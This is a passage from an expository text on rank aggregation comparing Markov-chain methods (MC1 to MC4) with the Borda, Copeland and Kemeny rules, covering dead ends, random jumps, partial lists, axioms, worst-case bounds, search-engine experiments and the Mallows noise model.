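where b is X's Borda score. Each vote for X over another candidate counts twice, because it gives the walk a chance to arrive from that candidate and removes a chance to leave for it. Sorting by this probability is the same as sorting by Borda score. For the 60 voters it is 0.326 for A, 0.367 for B and 0.307 for C. Later steps take account of the opponents' strength, which here widens B's lead without changing the order.

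With no tied pairs, MC4's formula has the same form, (1/m²) × (1 + 2w), where w is the number of pairwise contests X wins. One step of MC4 therefore ranks the candidates by Copeland score.

MC2's counterpart is the *geometric mean* of a candidate's positions, which is the nth root of their product. A ballot that places X in position r contributes

1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/m

to X's one-step score, since the walk may arrive from any candidate in position r or lower. This sum falls with r at roughly the rate at which log r rises, and sorting by geometric mean amounts to adding up logarithms. With three candidates, the contributions are 11/6 for first place, 5/6 for second and 1/3 for third. For the 60 voters, both methods give B, A, C.

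Dwork and colleagues state this link as exact, but it is only approximate. If one rater submits A, B, C and two submit C, B, A, then A's positions are 1, 3 and 3, and B is second every time. Their geometric means are 2.08 for A and 2 for B, which puts B above A. But after one step of MC2 their probabilities are equal, because they are proportional to 11/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 and 3 × 5/6, which both equal 2.5.

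### How far MC4 departs from Copeland

If the walk continues, MC4 can rank candidates differently from the Copeland scores. Freund and Williamson derive MC4's balance equation, in which a candidate's share is the sum of the shares of the candidates it beats, divided by the number of candidates that beat it.

For example, three raters rank five items. The first submits A, B, C, D, E; the second submits B, C, D, E, A; and the third submits E, A, B, C, D. A majority prefers the earlier letter in every pair except A and E, where E wins 2 to 1.

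| Candidate | Wins | MC4 share | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9/21 | (6 + 2 + 1)/1 |
| B | 3 | 6/21 | (2 + 1 + 3)/1 |
| C | 2 | 2/21 | (1 + 3)/2 |
| D | 1 | 1/21 | 3/3 |
| E | 1 | 3/21 | 9/3 |

MC4 ranks the candidates A, B, E, C, D. E finishes above C, even though C beats E and has more wins, because E's only win is over A, where the walk spends the most time. That win counts for more than C's wins over D and E. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, E, which overrules only the majority for E over A. Whether MC4's result is reasonable depends on how to interpret E's win. It could be evidence that E is better than its losses suggest, or it could be an upset that deserves little weight.

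### Dead ends

So far the walk has been able to reach any candidate from any other. If it can't, some candidates may end up with no share.

In Condorcet's first example, C beats both rivals and B beats A. An MC4 walk that reaches C never leaves, because no majority prefers another candidate to C. This makes C an *absorbing state*, as any Condorcet winner is under MC4. In the stationary distribution, C has a share of 1 and A and B each have a share of 0, so C ranks first but A and B are tied. Under the other three chains, a candidate is an absorbing state only if every rater who lists it ranks it first.

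A group of candidates can trap the walk in the same way. Dwork and colleagues call such a group a *sink* if the walk can reach every member from every other member but can never leave the group. (Freund and Williamson call it a source.) Dwork and colleagues rank the sink's members first, ordered by their shares within it, then delete them and run the chain again on the remaining candidates. In Condorcet's example, this puts C first. Once C is deleted, B becomes absorbing, so the final ranking is C, B, A.

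Ballots that list only some candidates can produce two sinks. Suppose two raters rank A above C and a third ranks B above C, with no other candidates on their ballots. From C, an MC3 walk is twice as likely to move to A as to B, and it never leaves either one. Dwork and colleagues suggest ordering sinks by the probability that the walk ends in each. With a uniform start, the walk ends at A with probability 5/9 and at B with probability 4/9, so A ranks above B.

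The chain may also have parts with no moves between them, and then the walk can't compare items in different parts. This happens to MC4 with the two opposite ballots A, B, C and C, B, A. No majority supports any move, so the walk stays where it began. Whether this happens depends on how the programmer treats tied pairs. In Wang and colleagues' version, the walk also moves when a pair is tied, and the result is an ordinary three-way tie.

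### Random jumps

The second repair comes from PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for scoring web pages by their links. PageRank models a surfer who usually follows a link from the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page. In a rank-aggregation chain, the walk follows its usual rule with probability 1 − α and jumps to a random candidate with probability α. Each entry p of the transition matrix becomes

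(1 − α)p + α/m

The walk can now reach every candidate from every other, and it always has some chance of staying where it is. Such a chain is *ergodic*, so it has a unique stationary distribution, which gives every candidate a positive share. In Condorcet's first example with α at 0.15, MC4's shares are 0.769 for C, 0.161 for B and 0.070 for A, the same order that the sink procedure gives.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) encountered absorbing states in *Can LLMs Rank?* when they simulated rankings from one comparison per pair. They used Rank Centrality, a related chain that Negahban, Oh and Shah designed for pairwise comparisons. An item that won all its comparisons received all the stationary probability, so every other item scored zero. Adding a jump probability of 0.01 fixed this and left the rankings essentially unchanged when the comparisons were moderately noisy.

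Other users choose a much larger value. Lin's *Markov chain based rank aggregation* documents an R package that sets the parameter to 0.15 by default. (The package uses the name "MC2" for the majority chain, which is MC4 here.) The customary value in PageRank is also 0.15, but *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* notes that nobody has justified it analytically. The paper also argues that making jumps very rare does not produce a more meaningful ranking for real web graphs.

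The choice can change the result. These are MC4's shares for the three raters and five candidates above:

| Jump probability | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.143 | A, B, E, C, D |
| 0.15 | 0.360 | 0.283 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.138 | A, B, E, C, D |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.279 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.139 | A, B, C, E, D |

At the package's default, E is barely ahead of C, and at 0.2 C overtakes it.

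As α approaches 1, almost every ordinary step starts from a candidate drawn at random, as in the one-step procedure. Frequent jumps therefore bring MC4 close to Copeland's rule and MC3 close to Borda's. Freund and Williamson proved this for MC4, showing that a candidate with more wins always has a larger share when α is above 1 − 1/(2m + 1), which is 10/11 for five candidates. For lower values, they proved only that X ranks above Y if X has more than 1/α² times as many wins. At α = 0.15, this is about 44 times as many, so in most cases the result doesn't determine which candidate ranks higher.

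A more targeted repair is to add only the missing links. Dutkowski and Gambin (2007), in *On consensus biomarker selection*, applied MC1 to lists of blood-sample features that might indicate cancer. To keep the chain connected, they added a move from the top of each list to the bottom, with a probability small enough to have a negligible effect on the ranking.

### Lists that leave candidates out

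Dwork and colleagues designed the chains for metasearch, where the lists overlap only partly. They sent 38 queries to seven search engines and took the top 100 results from each. The average query returned about 423 different pages, of which 284 appeared on only one engine's list and fewer than two appeared on all seven. Most pairs of pages did not appear together on any list.

The chains need only small changes to handle lists that omit some candidates. When the walk is at candidate X, MC1, MC2 and MC3 use only the lists that include X. MC4 picks a candidate Y from all those on any list, and moves to Y if most of the lists that include both X and Y rank Y higher. The walk can also order candidates that no rater compared. If one rater ranks only A and B, in that order, and another ranks only B and C, in that order, the walk can move from C to B and from B to A but not back, so every chain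 ranks them A, B, C.

When the evidence is mixed, unequal coverage can distort the result. Suppose ten raters compare only A and B, and prefer A by 6 to 4. Another ten compare only B and C, and prefer B by 6 to 4. MC4 ranks them A, B, C. MC3's shares are 0.36 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.16 for C, so B comes first although it lost to A. From B, the walk picks one of all 20 lists at random, and half the time that list doesn't include A, so the walk can't move to A. From A, it always picks a list that compares A with B. B's share is larger partly because more raters considered it, and MC1 and MC2 put B first for the same reason.

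As with the Kemeny rule, the result also depends on what a blank means. Consider again the case where the 23 voters with the ballot A, B, C write down only A:

| What a blank means | A | B | C | MC3 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C tied below A | 0.316 | 0.307 | 0.377 | C, A, B |
| No comparison | 0.129 | 0.398 | 0.473 | C, B, A |

C comes first under both readings, although it is last when all 60 ballots are complete. Under the second reading, A loses the benefit of 23 first places, because a list with only one name doesn't compare it with any other.

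*Top-k lists*, which give only a rater's first k candidates, raise this question whenever a candidate is missing. Zou, Mwesigwa and colleagues (2024), in *Rank Aggregation Methods and Tools in Genomic Data Analysis*, distinguish them from partial lists, where an item may be absent because a laboratory never measured it. A user who knows which case applies can record it. *Rank aggregation of independent genetic screen results highlights new strategies* assigned rank k + 1, directly below the listed genes, to genes that a screen had tested without a significant result. Lin's package lets the user specify the items each rater could have chosen from.

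Dutkowski and Gambin used top-k lists. They ranked the features by four statistical criteria and took the top 100 from each list, which gave them 242 different features to combine. They then trained programs to recognise cancer from the highest-ranked features. On both of their datasets, the better of the two chains they tried gave more accurate results than three of the four original lists, but did not beat the best one. They picked MC4 for one dataset and MC1 for the other after seeing the results, so the comparison somewhat favours the chains.

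### Running time

Filling in the transition matrix takes about m²n operations, since each of the n rankings can contain information about up to m² ordered pairs. Solving the balance equations by standard methods takes about m³ more. Dwork and colleagues write the total, m²n + m³, as n²k + n³, where n is the number of candidates and k is the number of rankings. For 1,000 candidates and ten rankings, this is about a billion operations, most of them spent on the equations. No known exact method for the Kemeny rule has a polynomial bound on its running time.

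*Power iteration* avoids solving the equations by starting from any distribution and repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix, as in the table of steps for the 60 voters. Each multiplication takes about m² operations, so the total depends on how many multiplications the chain needs. According to *Jordan Canonical Form of the Google Matrix*, random jumps guarantee that the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as (1 − α)ᵗ. With α at 0.15, 43 steps are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of its original size. For 1,000 candidates, that means about 43 million operations instead of a billion. With α at 0.01, the same guarantee takes 688 steps, though many chains converge much faster.

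Dwork and colleagues also suggest simulating the walk without computing the matrix. Preparation takes time proportional to mn, the length of the input, and each move then usually takes about n operations. They expect around m moves to be enough to identify the top few candidates, which is often all a search engine needs.

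## What Markov-chain rankings guarantee, and how close they come to Kemeny

All four chains treat raters alike and candidates alike. With complete ballots, they also rank X above Y whenever every rater does. In that case X has at least as many votes as Y against any third candidate, so the walk moves to X more readily than to Y and leaves it less readily. The chains differ most clearly on the extended Condorcet criterion, which requires that if every member of a group beats every candidate outside it, the whole group ranks above those candidates.

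### MC4 meets the Condorcet criterion, and the others do not

MC4 meets the criterion if the programmer handles dead ends by ranking the sink first, deleting it and running the chain again. Suppose every member of a group G beats every candidate outside it. An MC4 walk moves only from a candidate to one that beats it, so it can step from any outsider directly into G but can never leave G. No outsider can therefore belong to a sink, and the first candidates ranked and deleted all come from G. The same argument applies to whatever remains of G, so the procedure ranks all of G before any outsider.

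Without the repair, MC4 can fail, as in Condorcet's first example, where B beats A but ties with it at zero.

Random jumps are another way to meet the criterion. Freund and Williamson show that MC4 ranks X above Y if X beats everyone Y beats and at least one other candidate. Their calculation also works with any jump probability below 1. A member of G beats all the outsiders, and an outsider can beat only other outsiders, so the member always has the larger share.

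Dwork and colleagues remark that the orderings from their chains need not satisfy the criterion. This is true of MC1, MC2 and MC3, but not of MC4 with their repair. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Peter is the Condorcet winner, but MC1, MC2 and MC3 all rank Paul first, as Borda's rule does. The stationary probabilities under MC3 are 0.465 for Paul, 0.423 for Peter and 0.112 for Jack.

MC1, MC2 and MC3 violate the criterion more severely on a profile from Freund and Williamson. Of 60 raters, 59 submit A, B, C and one submits C, A, B. A and B both beat C by 59 to 1, yet all three chains rank C above B. Every rater prefers A to B, so the walk can't move from A to B. Under MC3, it spends almost all its time on A and can leave only through the one dissenting ballot, which takes it to C.

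### Multiplying votes where Borda adds them

With three candidates and complete ballots, solving the balance equations shows that MC3 ranks each candidate by the product of its votes against its two rivals. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the products are 33 × 25 = 825 for A, 27 × 42 = 1,134 for B and 35 × 18 = 630 for C, which gives the ranking B, A, C. Borda's rule ranks by the sum of the same two numbers. In the profile with one dissenter, B has no votes against A, so its product is 0, while C's is 1 × 1 = 1.

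MC3 lacks the consistency that Borda's rule has because it involves multiplication. Suppose one group of 20 raters submits seven ballots ranking A > B > C, three B > C > A, five C > A > B and five C > B > A. A second group submits two ballots ranking A > B > C, two A > C > B, four C > A > B and twelve C > B > A.

| Electorate | A against B | A against C | B against C | Products for A, B, C | MC3 ranking |
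|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 12 to 8 | 7 to 13 | 10 to 10 | 84, 80, 130 | C, A, B |
| Second 20 | 8 to 12 | 4 to 16 | 2 to 18 | 32, 24, 288 | C, A, B |
| All 40 | 20 to 20 | 11 to 29 | 12 to 28 | 220, 240, 812 | C, B, A |

Each group produces the same full ranking, but together they produce a different one. MC4 also fails consistency. The Slater rule's example shows this too, because adding a voter with the ballot A, B, C to Condorcet's 60 voters leaves MC4's three-way tie unchanged.

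MC3 also treats wins and losses differently. Under the Kemeny and Borda rules, reversing every ballot reverses the result, but this is not always true of MC3. It ranked the candidates A, C, B in the example of 60 raters with one dissenter, yet if those raters reverse their ballots, it returns C, B, A instead of B, C, A. Someone who wants to penalise heavy losses could therefore run MC3 on reversed ballots and reverse the output. With complete ballots, this is the method that *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) calls *dual fair bets*.

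Near-duplicates affect MC4 as well as the Kemeny rule. In the crime-policy version of the 60 votes, suppose every voter places a second version of B (B₂) directly below the first (B₁). MC4's three-way tie is replaced by the ranking A, B₁, C, B₂, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A gains because it now has two wins, and C is ranked between the two versions of B, although every voter placed them side by side.

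### Four voters change their minds

Suppose four of the 23 voters with the ballot A, B, C switch to B, A, C. A had led B 33 to 27, but now B leads A 31 to 29 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

| Rule | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| MC4 | three-way tie | B, C, A |
| MC3 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Kemeny | B, C, A | B, C, A |

MC4 goes from ranking no candidate above another to a complete ranking, because it uses only the directions of the arrows, and a one-vote change in a majority can reverse an arrow. MC3's shares move gradually, with A falling from 0.324 to 0.294 and B rising from 0.399 to 0.436. The Kemeny ranking already placed B above A despite A's narrow majority, so it stays the same when that majority disappears.

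If only three voters switch, A and B tie at 30 votes each, and MC4's result depends on how the program handles ties. If the walk stays put when a pair ties, the repaired ranking is B, C, A. If the walk can move in either direction between tied candidates, B comes first with a share of 0.5, and A and C tie at 0.25.

The original three-way tie is hard to avoid for any method that uses only the winner of each pair. *Axiomatic and Erdős-Moon approaches to tournament rankings* (2025) notes that a three-candidate cycle has no fair ranking without ties under virtually every known set of fairness axioms, because the candidates' positions in the cycle are symmetrical. The 60 ballots lack this symmetry, though, because their pairwise margins differ.

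### Axioms for related random walks

With complete ballots, MC3's balance equations are those of the *fair-bets* method, which Daniels (1969) and Moon and Pullman (1970) proposed for tournaments. Slutzki and Volij (2002) explain the name in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*. A bet on A pays the loser's score each time A wins and costs A's own score each time A loses. The scores are fair if the bet on every candidate breaks even. For the 60 voters, with MC3's shares as the scores, a bet on A earns 33 × 0.399 + 25 × 0.277 = 20.1 from A's wins and loses 62 × 0.324 = 20.1 from A's losses.

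Slutzki and Volij prove that only the fair-bets method satisfies three axioms:

- If all players have the same number of wins and the same number of losses, they all get the same score.
- Starting from such a tie, extra matches that the two players split evenly do not break it. (Slutzki and Volij call this neutrality, which is confusing, since Young and Levenglick use the word for treating candidates alike.)
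- Multiplying one player's losses against every opponent by a constant divides that player's score, relative to the others, by the same constant.

When no pair ties, MC4 is the fair-bets method applied to the majority results, with one match per pair. MC1 is a version of the *invariant method*, in which a player's score is its fair-bets score times its number of losses. MC1 also counts each rater as tying every candidate with itself. Slutzki and Volij leave such self-links out of their main results but say the results extend to them. For the invariant method, the third axiom instead requires that multiplying a player's losses leave every score unchanged. Slutzki and Volij say that Palacios-Huerta and Volij had already characterised this method by other axioms, for ranking academic journals.

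The two versions of the third axiom suit different data. Slutzki and Volij recommend the invariant method for web links, because a page loses nothing by linking to others, and fair bets for tournaments, where one player's win is another's loss. Ballots resemble tournaments in this respect, which is an argument for MC3 over MC1.

The axiomatic argument for MC3 is weaker than the one Young and Levenglick's theorem provides for the Kemeny rule. With complete ballots, every pair of candidates gets the same total number of votes. Multiplying one candidate's losses breaks that equality, so the third axiom concerns data that complete ballots can't produce. The MC3 theorem shows that MC3 satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't rule out other methods for complete ballots.

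MC3 and fair bets can rank items differently when ballots are partial. In the earlier example, where A beat B and B beat C, each by 6 to 4, MC3 put B first because more raters had considered it. Fair bets puts A first, with scores of 0.474 for A, 0.316 for B and 0.211 for C. Anyone whose data has more raters for some items than others may therefore prefer to solve the fair-bets equations directly.

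Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, characterise PageRank without random jumps, where the walk always follows one of the current page's links, each with equal probability. They use five axioms:

- The names of the pages do not matter.
- A page gains from a link to itself, and the order of the other pages stays the same.
- A page may send its links through a "committee" of new pages that copy them.
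- Two pages with the same outgoing links, and no incoming links in common, can merge.
- If several equally ranked pages link only to one page, and it links to the same number of others, that page can be removed and the pages on either side linked one to one.

None of the four standard chains is this walk. MC4 is the most similar, but it often stays at its current candidate, and it stays longer on candidates with few losses. A version of MC1 in which each name enters the pool only once matches the walk exactly. The axioms are also hard to interpret for ballots, since web pages both cast and receive votes, while candidates only receive them. Neither theorem covers MC2, which requires more than pairwise counts.

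### How bad the worst cases are

Footrule matching never has more than twice the minimum disagreement. Freund and Williamson proved that the chains have no such fixed limit.

In the profile with one dissenter, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C has two disagreements with the 60 ballots, while the ranking A, C, B produced by MC1, MC2 and MC3 has 60. With n raters, the ratio of the chains' disagreements to Kemeny's is n/2, so it grows without limit even with only three candidates.

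MC4 gets that profile right, and the bad cases for it need more candidates. The following version of Freund and Williamson's construction has 20 candidates and 41 raters:

| Raters | Ballot, best first |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1, 2, 3, …, 20 |
| 20 | 2, 3, …, 20, 1 |
| 1 | 16, …, 20, 1, …, 15 |

Leaving candidate 1 aside, the first 40 raters agree completely, and lower numbers beat higher ones. They split evenly over candidate 1, so the last rater decides all its contests. It beats candidates 2 to 15 by one vote and loses to candidates 16 to 20 by one vote. The walk often visits candidate 1 and can leave it only for one of the last five, which gives them more of the walk's time than their other results deserve. MC4's ranking is

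2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 16, 17, 9, 18, 19, 10, 20, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15

Candidate 15 finishes below candidates 16 to 20, although 40 of the 41 raters placed it above them. The ranking contains 31 such reversals and has 1,665 disagreements, compared with 455 for the Kemeny ranking, which lists the candidates in order from 1 to 20. In Freund and Williamson's family of profiles, the ratio of these two counts grows in proportion to the number of candidates. It can't grow faster, because when a single majority cycle runs through all m candidates, every ranking has at most m times the minimum number of disagreements.

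Copeland's rule does much better here, with at most 499 disagreements however it breaks ties. Counting wins once avoids the damage from passing credit around the cycle. Random jumps help for the same reason. At a jump probability of 0.15, MC4 makes seven of the 31 reversals and has 730 disagreements.

Freund and Williamson also proved that Copeland's rule never exceeds 11 times the minimum. The proof combines three facts:

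- Copeland's rule is Borda's rule applied to the majority results, so it overrules at most five times as many majorities as necessary.
- Each majority that the Kemeny ranking overrules costs it disagreements with at least half the raters, so the number it overrules is at most 2K*/n, where K* is the minimum total and n the number of raters.
- Overruling a majority adds at most n disagreements to what any ranking must have on that pair.

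The total is therefore at most K* + 5 × 2K* = 11K*. The true limit is probably lower, and Freund and Williamson mention an unpublished proof of a 4K* limit by Fagin and colleagues.

The approximation factor for Copeland's rule and MC4 can't be below 2. Suppose 30 raters submit B, A, C, another 30 submit C, B, A, and one submits A, C, B. B beats A by 60 to 1, A beats C by 31 to 30, and C beats B by 31 to 30. Both methods use only the winner of each pair, and here the winners form a cycle, so all three candidates tie. Breaking the tie may produce A, B, C, which has 121 pairwise disagreements with the raters, while C, B, A has 62. The ratio approaches 2 as the two large groups grow equally. Adding random jumps to MC4 doesn't break the tie, because the majority results are symmetrical.

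### Seven search engines

These limits look alarming compared with the results of the first experiment, a metasearch test by Dwork and colleagues. They sent queries such as "affirmative action" and "lyme disease" to seven search engines, including Google, Altavista and Lycos. They then measured the average Kendall distance between each combined ranking and the engines' lists, counting only the pages on each list and dividing by the maximum possible distance.

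| Method | Distance | After local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Scaled footrule matching | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| MC3 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| MC2 | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| MC1 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 |

MC4 reversed about one pair in ten on a typical engine's list, and Borda's rule reversed more than one in five. Dwork and colleagues conclude that MC4 outperformed all the other methods, which is true for the Kendall distance but not for a footrule distance that adjusts for the length of each list. The matching method designed to minimise that footrule distance did better, at 0.137 to MC4's 0.181. Freund and Williamson report that Schalekamp and van Zuylen later found MC4 ahead of Borda's rule and several variants of KwikSort on other data.

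Borda's poor result may be due more to missing pages than to the rule itself. Two-thirds of the pages appeared on only one engine's list, and Borda's rule needs a score for every page that an engine left out. Dwork and colleagues note that every way of assigning these scores gives undesirable results in some cases. The comparison also has no figure for the Kemeny ranking, so it shows which method came closest to the engines' lists but not how much closer a ranking could have come.

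They also looked at nine pages they considered spam, meaning that at least two engines ranked them undeservedly high. Five of these pages had reached some engine's top ten. MC4 with local Kemenization placed none of the nine above 36th. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they chose the pages themselves.

### Predicting rankings with ties

The chains did much worse in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained decision trees to predict a ranking, possibly with ties, for each new case. They varied only the method that combined the training rankings within each branch, then compared the predictions with the true rankings of unseen cases. The table shows each method's average place among eight methods across 17 datasets, where 1 is best.

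| Method | Complete training rankings | 60% of positions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket pivot | 1.53 | 2.88 |
| Borda | 2.03 | 1.35 |
| Copeland | 2.68 | 2.88 |
| MC3 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
| MC1 | 5.26 | 5.79 |
| MC2 | 5.44 | 5.76 |
| MC4 | 6.59 | 6.59 |

Bucket pivot is related to KwikSort but allows ties. On one yeast protein dataset, the correlation with the true rankings was 0.772 for Borda's predictions, 0.593 for MC3's and 0.370 for MC4's.

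Much of this gap probably comes from how the methods handled ties. Wang and colleagues gave Borda's and Copeland's rules a tolerance that treats close results as ties, and for 15 of the datasets they chose the values that worked best on those same datasets. The chains had no tolerance, so they tied candidates only when their shares were equal. On film ratings, the choice of tolerance moved Copeland's score from 0.265, with a value predicted from the other datasets, to 0.443, with the best value.

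The program also handicapped MC4 by not repairing dead ends, which left everyone below a Condorcet winner tied at zero. The experiment is good evidence against using the chains this way, but it doesn't show how MC4 would do with dead ends repaired and a tolerance for near-ties.

### Why the averages can be good

A worst-case limit has to cover every possible profile, and the profiles on which the chains fail depend on balances that a few ballots can upset. In the 20-candidate example, two more raters with the ballot 1 to 20 would make candidate 1 the Condorcet winner, and MC4 with the repair would return the Kemeny ranking exactly. In the profile with one dissenter, MC3 would put B above C if one of the other 59 raters swapped A and B. Real rankings seldom have enough of these balances to spoil a whole list.

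Freund and Williamson compare MC4 to the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm that is fast in practice but very slow on some specially constructed problems. Researchers explained the simplex method's speed by studying what happens when they change the input slightly at random, and Freund and Williamson suggest trying the same for MC4. They do not themselves explain why MC4 does so well.

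A small distance between the combined ranking and the input lists is also no evidence that the lists are right. Dwork and colleagues' defence against spam fails when most of the search engines rank a spam page too high, a case they describe as "garbage in, garbage out". If four of the seven engines did this with the same page, a method could come closer to the lists by ranking that page high too. Dwork and colleagues also propose judging search engines by their distance from the combined ranking, which in this case would count against the three engines that ranked the page correctly.

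## What each method estimates when votes are noisy

A ranking can be close to the ballots and still be wrong. How much we can infer about the true ranking from the ballots depends on how raters make mistakes, so every statistical argument for a method starts from a *noise model*, which gives the probability of each possible ballot under each possible true ranking.

### Condorcet's noise model

Condorcet assumed that a voter judges each pair of candidates separately and has the same probability p, greater than one half, of judging each pair correctly. If the judgements form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again. When the true order is A, B, C and p is 0.6, the ballot B, A, C has one wrong pair and two right ones, so a voter reaches it on the first attempt with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144.

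| Ballot | Wrong pairs | First attempt | After discarding cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.216 | 0.284 |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 1 | 0.144 each | 0.189 each |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 2 | 0.096 each | 0.126 each |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| a cycle | 1 or 2 | 0.240 in total | none |

Discarding the cycles divides every other probability by the same number, here 0.76, so each extra wrong pair still multiplies a ballot's probability by (1 − p)/p, which is 2/3. Writing φ for this ratio, r for the ballot, t for the truth and d for the Kendall tau distance,

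Pr(r given t) = φ^d(r, t) / Z

This is the *Mallows model*, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, who published it in 1957. Z is the sum of φ^d(r, t) over all rankings r. Z is the same for every true ranking t, because renaming the candidates turns any true ranking into any other.

Voters don't fill in long ballots this way, since with ten candidates and p at 0.6, only about one attempt in 2.3 million avoids a cycle. Discarding cycles also makes voters more likely to order some pairs correctly than others. They still order neighbours in the true ranking correctly with probability p, but in the example they order A and C correctly 66 per cent of the time.

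### Kemeny rankings as the most likely truths

If the n voters make their mistakes independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of the ballots' probabilities. The exponents add up to the total disagreement K(t), so

Pr(profile given t) = φ^K(t) / Zⁿ

Since φ is below 1, this is largest when K(t) is smallest. The Kemeny rankings are therefore the *maximum likelihood* estimates of the true ranking, meaning they make the observed votes most probable. Finding them doesn't require knowing p. If every ranking was equally likely to be the true one before the vote, the Kemeny rankings are also the most likely to be true given the votes.

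The value of p does determine how confident to be in the most likely ranking. For Condorcet's 60 voters, the ranking B, C, A has 76 disagreements and the ranking A, B, C has 80. At p = 0.6, B, C, A is therefore 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times as likely as A, B, C.

| p | B, C, A relative to A, B, C | Probability that B, C, A is the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.2 times | 27% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 times | 62% |
| 0.6 | 5.1 times | 82% |
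| 0.7 | 29.6 times | 97% |

The 60 ballots themselves fit best with p at about 0.56, where the ratio is 2.8 and the probability 69 per cent.

Multiplying probabilities also explains why the Kemeny rule is consistent. If one ranking makes two groups' votes most probable separately, it makes the combined votes most probable too. The same holds for any noise model in which ballots are independent, so a rule that violates consistency can't be the maximum likelihood ranking rule for any such model. This excludes MC3 and MC4, which are both inconsistent. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that Copeland's rule and ranked pairs are also excluded, but that scoring rules such as Borda's do maximise likelihood under their own noise models (Rey 2021, *Truth-Tracking in Voting*). Exclusion is a limited objection to a rule, because the most likely ranking is not always the most useful estimate.

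### Three things to estimate

Someone who wants the truth from noisy votes could be after the single most likely ranking, the ranking with the fewest expected mistakes, or the candidate most likely to be the best. Condorcet's example with 81 voters, where Peter beats Paul by a single vote and both beat Jack easily, shows that the answers can differ. With p at only 0.51, the six possible truths have these probabilities:

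| Ranking | Total margin overruled | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, Jack | 0 | 43.3% |
| Paul, Peter, Jack | 1 | 41.6% |
| Paul, Jack, Peter | 40 | 8.7% |
| Peter, Jack, Paul | 57 | 4.4% |
| Jack, Peter, Paul | 96 | 0.9% |
| Jack, Paul, Peter | 97 | 0.9% |

The most likely ranking puts Peter first. But Paul is more likely to be the best candidate, with probability 50.4 per cent against Peter's 47.8 per cent, because Paul also tops the third ranking. Paul is above Peter with probability 51.3 per cent, so the order Paul, Peter, Jack has the fewest expected mistakes, 0.66 compared with 0.68 for the Kemeny ranking.

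When p is above about 0.515, Peter comes first on all three counts. Condorcet insisted that Peter should win with this profile, while Borda's rule elects Paul. Under Condorcet's own model, the answer to this old dispute depends on how accurate the voters' judgement is.

The ranking with the fewest expected mistakes is also a kind of Kemeny ranking, in which the ballots are the possible true rankings, each weighted by its probability. A ballot with more than half the weight always wins under the Kemeny rule, so a ranking that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true also has the fewest expected mistakes. The most probable ranking can differ from the one with the fewest expected mistakes only when no ranking is more than 50 per cent likely, which is common with many candidates or few votes.

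### Why Borda's rule finds the best candidate in heavy noise

Young argued in 1988 that when p is close to one half, the candidate most likely to be the best is the Borda winner. Elkind and Shah write in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that his calculation appears to be flawed, because it treats the pairwise comparisons as independent even though a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) proved in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* that the result still holds for the Mallows model.

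The probability that X is best is proportional to the sum of φ^K(r) over all rankings r with X at the top. When p is close to one half, φ is 1 − ε for some tiny ε, and φ^K is very nearly 1 − εK. So the best candidate is probably the one whose rankings have the lowest average disagreement. Every ranking with X first disagrees with all the votes against X. Any pair of other candidates appears in one order in half of these rankings and in the opposite order in the rest, so it adds n/2 on average, whoever X is. With m candidates,

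average disagreement = votes against X + (n/2) × (m − 1)(m − 2)/2

Only the first term depends on X, and the candidate with the fewest votes against it has the highest Borda score. For the 60 voters, the averages are 81 for B, 92 for A and 97 for C.

The proof guarantees the result only under extreme noise, with φ within 2⁻²⁴³ of 1 for the 81 voters, although Paul stays ahead until φ falls to about 0.94. Simulations suggest the result is useful well beyond the range of the proof. With ten candidates, ten voters and p at 0.55, Procaccia and colleagues found that Borda's rule picked the best candidate much more often than the Kemeny rule, Copeland's rule and plurality, and almost as often as the true optimum. Its lead was smaller when p was 0.6.

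Another goal is to find the top k candidates in the right order. In heavy noise, the best rule for this is Borda's when k is 1 and the Kemeny rule when k covers all m candidates, with a different rule for each k in between. A search engine whose users read only the first few results might do better with the rule for a small k than with a full Kemeny ranking.

At the other extreme, when p is close to 1, the candidate most likely to be best always comes first in some Kemeny ranking. The noise level usually doesn't affect which candidate is most likely to be best. Elkind and Shah simulated profiles with five or seven candidates and five or seven voters, and in more than 80 per cent of them the same candidate was most likely to be best at every value of p.

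### Fewer mistakes than the Kemeny ranking

de Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, argue that the expected number of mistakes is usually the right target, since a ranking that is nearly correct is still useful. They simulated Mallows votes on six candidates with p at 2/3, and removed each candidate from each ballot with probability 0.7. The Kemeny rankings had about 0.5 more wrong pairs on average than the best possible rankings. Copeland's rule did significantly better than the Kemeny rule, and sometimes matched the optimum. The result was similar on a set of human judgements.

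The missing candidates probably explain much of this. A given pair appears together on only 9 per cent of such ballots, so five voters supply fewer than one comparison for every two pairs, and even 50 supply only four or five per pair. Many rankings then tie for the least disagreement. In an example that de Weerdt and colleagues give, the only ballot ranks A above B and omits C:

| Ranking | Disagreements | Expected mistakes |
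|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2/3 |
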